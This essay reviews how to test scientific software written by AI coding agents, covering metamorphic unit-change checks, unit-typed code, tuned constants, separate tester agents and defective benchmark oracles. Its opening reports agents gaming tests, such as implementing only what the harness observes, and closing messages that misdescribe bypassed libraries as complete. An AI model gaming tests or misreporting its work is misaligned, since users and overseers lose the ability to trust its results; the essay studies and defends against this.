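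Part of the disagreement is about intent, since "hacking" sounds like an accusation of cheating. Agents sometimes evade tests deliberately, but Zhao and colleagues found this to be rare compared with features that failed when combined. Ma and colleagues say early in their paper that the agent is not cheating, but their discussion leans towards the view that it knowingly gamed the tests. They cite agents' descriptions of their plans. In one run that bypassed the library, GPT-5.5 wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

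Such remarks are weak evidence of intent. In another run, Claude wrote that it would check the tests to find the minimum implementation needed, but its demo used the library for all four functions. The closing messages that describe complete libraries are also ambiguous, because an agent might write them either to mislead the user or because it had lost track of its own code.

The intent behind the stored-output compiler is easier to infer, but the agent was not solely responsible for the result. Codex wrote both the real compiler and the fake one, and the search software selected the fake by comparing two scores.

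## Test designs that expose these errors, and how far they extend trust

Tests aimed at a particular kind of error can rule out many more wrong programs than repeating the same sort of comparison. Each design catches only some errors, so the choice depends on which errors are likely.

### Absolute values at varied inputs

The most general check compares the program's output with an independent expected value, in a stated unit and without rescaling either number. It catches errors in magnitude that checks of a curve's shape miss, such as the spurious factor of h³ in CLAX-PT. Writing the units into the test also lets a reviewer check them against the specification.

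To expose tuned constants, the tester also has to vary every physical parameter, including those the user plans to keep fixed. Changing one parameter at a time reveals inputs the program ignores, and changing several together reveals mistakes in how the program combines them.

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues) describes eight projects in which researchers used coding agents on scientific software, mostly in genomics. OpenAI, which makes one of the agents, published the report in July 2026. The contributors described their own projects afterwards, and nobody independently reproduced most of the results, so the report is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

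In one of these projects, agents moved MHCflurry, a program that predicts which protein fragments cells display to the immune system, from one machine learning library to another. The contributors compared old and new predictions for 315 combinations of fragment and gene variant. Neural networks that looked identical kept giving slightly different results, partly because the two libraries handled the edges of an input differently by default. In another project, agents rewrote STAR, which maps RNA sequences onto a genome. To get past 90% agreement with the original, the contributors had to follow individual sequences through both programs.

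Varied inputs should include real data where possible. Contributors who replaced a set of quality-control tools for RNA sequencing found that many errors appeared only with full-sized public datasets.

Tests with varied inputs can still miss an error that stays within the tolerance everywhere, as the error from the constant α = 0.27 in CLAX-PT may have done. For a differentiable program, comparing derivatives as well as values could expose such an error, because the constant removed part of the output's dependence on the growth rate. Nguyen's appendix also mentions gradient errors in the version described in the paper, which the project fixed only later, although that version had passed its tests.

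### Changing the unit of length

A physical result can't depend on whether lengths are in metres or centimetres, so a tester can check a program without knowing any correct output. The tester runs the program, converts every input to another unit, runs it again, and checks whether the output has changed as its dimension requires. This required relationship between the outputs on two related inputs is called a metamorphic relation.

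Let λ be the factor by which the numbers for all lengths grow, so λ = 100 for a change from metres to centimetres. A wavenumber k is one over a length, so its number shrinks by λ. A power spectrum has the dimension of volume, so its number grows by λ³. If P is the output before the change and P′ the output after it, a correct program gives

P′(k/λ) = λ³P(k).

Suppose a program makes a dimensional error and returns F(k) = kP(k), with one power of k too many. After the change of unit it returns

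F′(k/λ) = (k/λ) × λ³P(k) = λ²F(k),

which is too small by a factor of λ. The tester can make λ as large as necessary, so the error can't hide inside a tolerance.

If the program returns F(k) = cP(k), where c is a pure number such as a stray 2π, then F′(k/λ) = cλ³P(k) = λ³F(k), and the program passes. The test also misses both h errors in CLAX-PT, since h stays the same when the unit of length changes. It misses α too, because α is a pure number multiplying another pure number, k²Σ².

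Changing the units from metres to centimetres exposes the constant in the pendulum program that returns 2.006√L. A one-metre pendulum on Earth then has L = 100 and g = 981, and its period should still be 2.006 seconds, but the program returns 20.06.

| What the program computes | Metres: L = 1, g = 9.81 | Centimetres: L = 100, g = 981 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2π√(L/g), the correct formula | 2.006 | 2.006 | Passes |
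| 2πL/√g | 2.006 | 20.06 | Fails |
| 2.006√L | 2.006 | 20.06 | Fails |
| √L × (5.517 − 0.358g) | 2.005 | −3,457 | Fails |
| √(L/g), with 2π missing | 0.319 | 0.319 | Passes |
| 2.006, a bare constant | 2.006 | 2.006 | Passes |

The program in the fourth row, tuned to match both the Earth and the Moon, returns a negative period when the inputs are converted to centimetres. The bare constant passes this test because the correct period doesn't change either, but switching from seconds to milliseconds exposes it. No change of units exposes the missing 2π.

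A correct program can also fail when the test changes units. If a programmer writes the 0.2 h/Mpc boundary in the integral for Σ² as the bare number 0.2, it will represent a different physical scale in the new units, and the results will shift slightly. An unconverted absolute tolerance causes the same problem. The tester still learns that the program contains a hidden number with a unit, which is worth knowing before someone uses the program with other units.

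### Relations specific to the problem

Other metamorphic relations come from the physics of a particular problem. Hamdi and colleagues found that wrong finite element programs often relied on general consistency checks, but one such check helped a coding agent find an error. The agent had written a program for the deformation of a rubber-like material, and its first version matched an analytical solution to within about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹.

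A separate testing agent then tried other loads and meshes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. After the coding agent corrected one part of the calculation, four still failed. The testing agent also moved the object's whole boundary by the same distance, which should move every interior point with it, but the program put an interior point in the wrong place. The coding agent traced this error to a wrong derivative of a shape function, one of the simple formulas that approximate movement inside an element. The third version passed all 27 tests accumulated by then, as well as the benchmark's own.

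The uniform shift exposed this error because shape functions add up to 1 at every point, so their derivatives must add up to 0. If one derivative is wrong, the sum usually isn't 0, and the program treats the shift as stretching. The test misses a transposed Jacobian matrix because the derivatives still add up to 0.

A relation of this kind could also have exposed α, because the correct factor, 1 + k²Σ², cancels the damping at first order. With x = k²Σ², the tree-level spectrum loses a fraction 1 − e⁻ˣ(1 + x) of the wiggles, or about x²/2 when x is small, so halving x should cut the loss to about a quarter. From x = 0.1 to x = 0.05, the loss falls from 0.47% to 0.12%. With α = 0.27, it falls only by about half, from 7.1% to 3.6%. This test needs no output from CLASS-PT, but only someone who knows why the factor is there would think of it, and that person could also reject α by reading the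 formula.

Simulation-based calibration is a stricter test for statistical programs. The tester draws parameter values from the model's assumed distribution, simulates data from them, and runs the program on that data. The program returns a set of likely values, and over many repetitions the true value should be equally likely to hold any rank among them. Li and colleagues describe a project in which agents added new sampling methods to a rewrite of bayesm, a Bayesian statistics package. The new methods gave plausible averages, but calibration and other diagnostic checks exposed defects in them.

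### Unit-typed code

In unit-typed code, each number carries its unit, and the software checks the units in every operation. Pint and Astropy provide this for Python. Adding metres to seconds raises an error, and adding metres to feet triggers a conversion. If a pendulum program declares that it returns a time, the formula 2πL/√g causes an error because its result is in seconds times the square root of a metre.

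Unit checking catches dimensional errors and most unit errors at the line where they occur, even when the inputs equal 1. It cannot catch a missing 2π or a wrong transform length, because neither has units. If a programmer declares the Hubble parameter h as a unit, a spurious h³ also causes a mismatch.

An agent can defeat the unit check unintentionally by giving the constant 2.006 the unit of seconds per square root of a metre, so that 2.006√L has the correct dimension, time. Units are also lost whenever a program writes bare numbers to a file or passes them to a library that accepts only bare numbers. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because of such a file, and unit types would have helped only if the file had recorded its unit or the program reading it had declared the unit actually used. The argument for unit types is based on how they work, not on measurements with coding agents.

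### Unexplained constants and unused code

Nguyen recommends an automatic check before an agent commits its work, which sets each tuned coefficient to a boundary value, such as 0, and reruns the suite. If every test still passes, either the program doesn't need the coefficient or the suite doesn't test the term that contains it. If some tests fail, the coefficient matters, but as with α, this doesn't show whether its value is right. The check therefore produces a list of coefficients that need an explanation, and someone has to judge the explanations.

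For that step, Nguyen suggests a "physics audit" in which the agent is asked, after it introduces any parameter, what physical quantity the parameter corresponds to. In CLAX-PT the agent gave the right answer about α as soon as Nguyen asked, so an automated question might also have worked. But OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a web page that summarises the field report, notes that agents often expressed confidence in work that contained clear errors. A useful answer therefore names a source that a person can look up, such as a line in the reference code or an equation in a paper.

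Asking this question can't reveal a missing factor, because there is no constant to ask about. It also would not have revealed that the CLAX-PT agent's damping ignored direction.

Disabling code, as Ma and colleagues did with the bypassed libraries, shows whether the tests depend on it. A physicist can do the same with one term of a formula. If deleting the b₄ term from CLAX-PT makes no test fail, the suite can't detect a wrong factor in that term either. This crude form of mutation analysis gives little evidence about whether the remaining code is right.

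### Which checks expose which errors

The table applies each check to one example of each error:

- unit error: a pendulum program returns minutes when the user expects seconds
- dimensional error: 2πL/√g
- normalisation error: a missing 2π
- missing input: 2.006√L
- tuned pure number: α = 0.27
- wrong structure: damping that ignores direction
- unused code: a library that the demo bypasses

It assumes a tight tolerance and correct expected values. "Maybe" means that the result depends on the test inputs, the tolerance or someone's judgement.

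| Check | Unit error | Dimensional error | Normalisation error | Missing input | Tuned pure number | Wrong structure | Unused code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values at one point | Yes | Maybe | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Absolute values, every parameter varied | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maybe | Yes | No |
| Constants set to boundary values | No | No | No | Maybe | Maybe | No | No |
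| Changing the unit of length | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unit-typed code | Yes | Yes | No | Maybe | No | No | No |
| Source of every constant | Maybe | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Disabling code | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Of the checks in the table, only the comparisons of absolute values expose the missing 2π and the wrong damping. A user needs an independent expected value to make those comparisons.

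### Separate agents for coding and testing

Another way to strengthen tests is to have a different agent write them. Hamdi and colleagues tried this with Claude Fable 5.1, their best programmer, and GPT-6 Astra, their best test writer. Both agents received the specification. The coding agent could run its program at most three times before handing it over. The testing agent received a compiled copy that it could run but not read, so the code could not directly influence the expected values in its tests. It sent back written comments and the names of the failing tests, and it kept its tests for the next version. Only the testing agent could decide when to submit.

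| Set-up | Estimated chance that all three of three attempts succeed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, single response | 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, single response | 79.4% |
| Fable writes the code, Astra tests it | 84.7% |
| Astra writes the code, Fable tests it | 88.8% |

These figures overstate the second agent's contribution, because the models in the single-response trials could not run code. Letting a single agent run and revise its code raised the same measure from 65.9% to 77.1% for Claude Opus 5, though it did nothing for GPT-5.6 Luna. Hamdi and colleagues did not test Fable or Astra as single agents, so the gain from adding a tester is unknown. They call the trial exploratory and leave a comparison at equal compute to future work.

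The better pairing, with Astra as the coder, produced six wrong programs in 85 attempts, and the reversed pairing produced ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The testing agent had approved all 16. The better pairing's six wrong programs all came from two of the 17 tasks. It failed more often than it succeeded on those two tasks, so the testing agent's approval was little evidence that a program for them was correct.

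Sion and April ran a more controlled comparison. They registered their main hypotheses in advance and inserted 46 faults into correct versions of the three Python services they studied. They counted how many faults different sets of tests detected, averaged over five runs.

| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| The agent that built the program | 85.1% |
| The same model in a new session, from the specification only | 90.6% |
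| The same model in a new session, from the specification and then also the code | 95.4% |
| A model from another company, from the specification and then also the code | 85.1% |

The new session that also saw the code tied with the builder on 34 of the 46 faults, did better on 11, and did worse on one. The builder had usually handled the relevant cases correctly in its own program but had not tested them.

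GPT-5.5, which came from another company, detected no more faults than the builder's own tests did. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been a weaker tester on these tasks. Hamdi and colleagues' results don't contradict this finding, because both of their pairings used models from different companies, with no same-model pairing for comparison. For now, there is better evidence for testing in a new session than for switching to another company's model.

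### Feedback from physics tests

When no reference implementation exists, an expert can write down conditions that any correct program must satisfy. In Sharma and Raman's method, Chain of Unit-Physics, agents write several candidate programs, run them against such conditions and revise them until they pass. On the hydrogen ignition problem, four of five runs produced a working program, usually after five or six rounds. Its results differed from those of an expert's program by 0.0031% on average. None of the commercial models and agents that Sharma and Raman tried solved the problem.

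The result is promising, but it comes from a single problem and doesn't isolate the effect of the physics tests. The successful system also used four parallel candidates and repeated rounds of repair, and the other systems did not receive the expert's conditions. The comparison with the expert's program varied only the temperature, so it would have missed a wrong dependence on the fuel mixture or on pressure, which was held at one atmosphere.

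One of the published conditions also looks too strict. It requires the mass fractions to add up to 1 within 10⁻¹⁶, but in standard 64-bit floating point, the closest number below 1 is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ away. Taken literally, the condition is met only when the computed sum is exactly 1, so rounding would make many correct programs fail.

*Execution-Grounded Agents* describes Oracle-Guided Trajectory Search, which samples several candidate programs and runs an oracle on each. The oracle reports crashes, numerical deviations and violations of rules from the scientific field, and the search continues from the candidate with the most informative feedback. With this method, Llama-3.1-70b, an older open model, passed 42 of 50 scientific coding tasks (84%), up from 29 (58%). The final score seems to come from the same oracles that guided the search. If so, the gain shows that feedback helps a model write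 programs that pass the oracle's checks, but not that those programs would pass tests the search had not used.

### When the oracle is wrong

All of these methods depend on the tests being right. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark in which agents repair scientific software that no longer runs or write industrial programs from public specifications. While building and auditing it, the team found 28 defects in the hidden tests, including 24 that rejected correct work and two that accepted wrong work. In all but one case, the team had first blamed the model.

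The 28 cases are only those in which the researchers found a defect in the tests, so they don't show that most failures in the benchmark were the tests' fault. The ratio of 24 to two may also be misleading, because someone will investigate the failure when a test rejects a good program, but there is no failure to investigate when a test accepts a bad one.

Two defects caused tests to accept wrong work. The first was in a fluid dynamics task, where the researchers showed that a 134-line program could get full marks without simulating any fluid. The program evaluated formulas printed in the specification and always reported zero for the divergence, which measures whether the simulated flow creates or destroys fluid. The test relied on this reported value instead of calculating the divergence from the program's output. The three strongest models had written real solvers, but because the test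 didn't require one, the researchers withdrew an earlier claim based on these scores. The second defect was a scoring rule that gave full marks for passing 90% of cases, so a circuit-design program got full marks with 12 of 13 designs right and a proven error in the remaining one.

Liu and colleagues recommend three precautions:

- Solve each test case by the method that the specification prescribes, and check that the result meets the tolerance. This revealed four tolerances that the prescribed methods could not meet.
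- Investigate the test when several independently written programs agree with each other but not with the expected value. Three models gave identical currency figures because the reference contained a scale factor that the specification never mentioned.
- Recalculate any reported quantity from the program's actual output.

Agreement between models is only a reason to investigate. In one case, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the reference value, yet the reference was right, because the benchmark had repaired a self-intersecting shape before measuring it but not before grading. Models can also share a mistake. Sharma and Raman noticed that models from different companies tended to choose the same set of chemical reactions for hydrogen, one designed mainly for methane, probably because it appears most often in online examples.

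A faulty test can also lead an agent to damage a correct program. The field report describes a project called HelixForge, which inserts known mutations into DNA data. An audit there wrongly reported an imbalance, and the agent changed correct code in response. In Sion and April's study, 282 of the 323 tests that had seemed invalid did so because the software that ran them called them without their inputs. The researchers learned of the problem because a coding agent refused to change its program and explained why the tests were failing.

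Even a low rate of wrong tests matters if a single failure blocks a program. If each test independently has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, a suite of 100 has about a 50% chance of containing at least one wrong test. In Sion and April's study, 0.7% of the tests from the most successful set-up were wrong. After the researchers corrected for the software error, these tests still blocked a correct program in eight of 15 cases.

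### Supervision and model capability

The MHCflurry project is evidence against Nguyen's conclusion that supervision mattered more than model capability in producing trustworthy output. In early 2025, Sergey Feldman spent a week trying to move the program to the new library with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. He finished one component in about 200 commits and gave up. A year later, newer models completed the move in under two months. Feldman thinks the task was "practically impossible until Opus 4.5" and that the tools around the model were probably not the main obstacle.

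The later attempt used newer models, but it also had better tools, a second agent as reviewer and a fixed standard for accepting the result. The contributors report that the agents still introduced subtle errors, which took a great deal of human questioning to remove.

The finite element study better separates the effect of model capability from that of the working procedure. Models with the same instructions and tools differed widely in how often they wrote correct programs, so capability clearly mattered. Letting DeepSeek V4 Flash run and revise its code doubled its success rate, so the working procedure mattered too. These results don't show which factor matters more in general.

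Nguyen's claim is more convincing if "trustworthy" means what a user can justifiably believe about a program. A better model writes fewer wrong programs, but the user still can't tell which ones are wrong. Nguyen's question about α revealed one such program. In HI.SIM, another project in the field report, the agent worked almost without supervision after a single prompt. Its task was to make a DNA simulator faster without changing the output, so it could compare every byte of the new output with the original. The amount of supervision a project needs probably depends a lot on whether such a comparison is possible.

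### Whether tests suffice for compilers

Nguyen's other claim, that oracle tests are sufficient for a compiler, was not true of the tests Carlini's agents had. The agents' compiler still failed to build some projects, needed GCC for one boot stage and accepted many invalid programs. Someone could write a test for each of these defects, so the claim is more plausible if it is about what tests could achieve in principle.

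But the same argument applies to much of CLAX-PT. CLASS-PT can supply expected values for any cosmology, just as GCC can compile any valid C program. The more important difference is that compiler tests can usually check for exact results, while a comparison between two physics codes needs a tolerance. α passed because its errors fell within that tolerance.

A stricter limit would not have solved this. If the errors Nguyen reports for the two versions are comparable, the version with α matched CLASS-PT more closely than the correct version did, so any single limit loose enough to accept the correct version would also have accepted the one with α.
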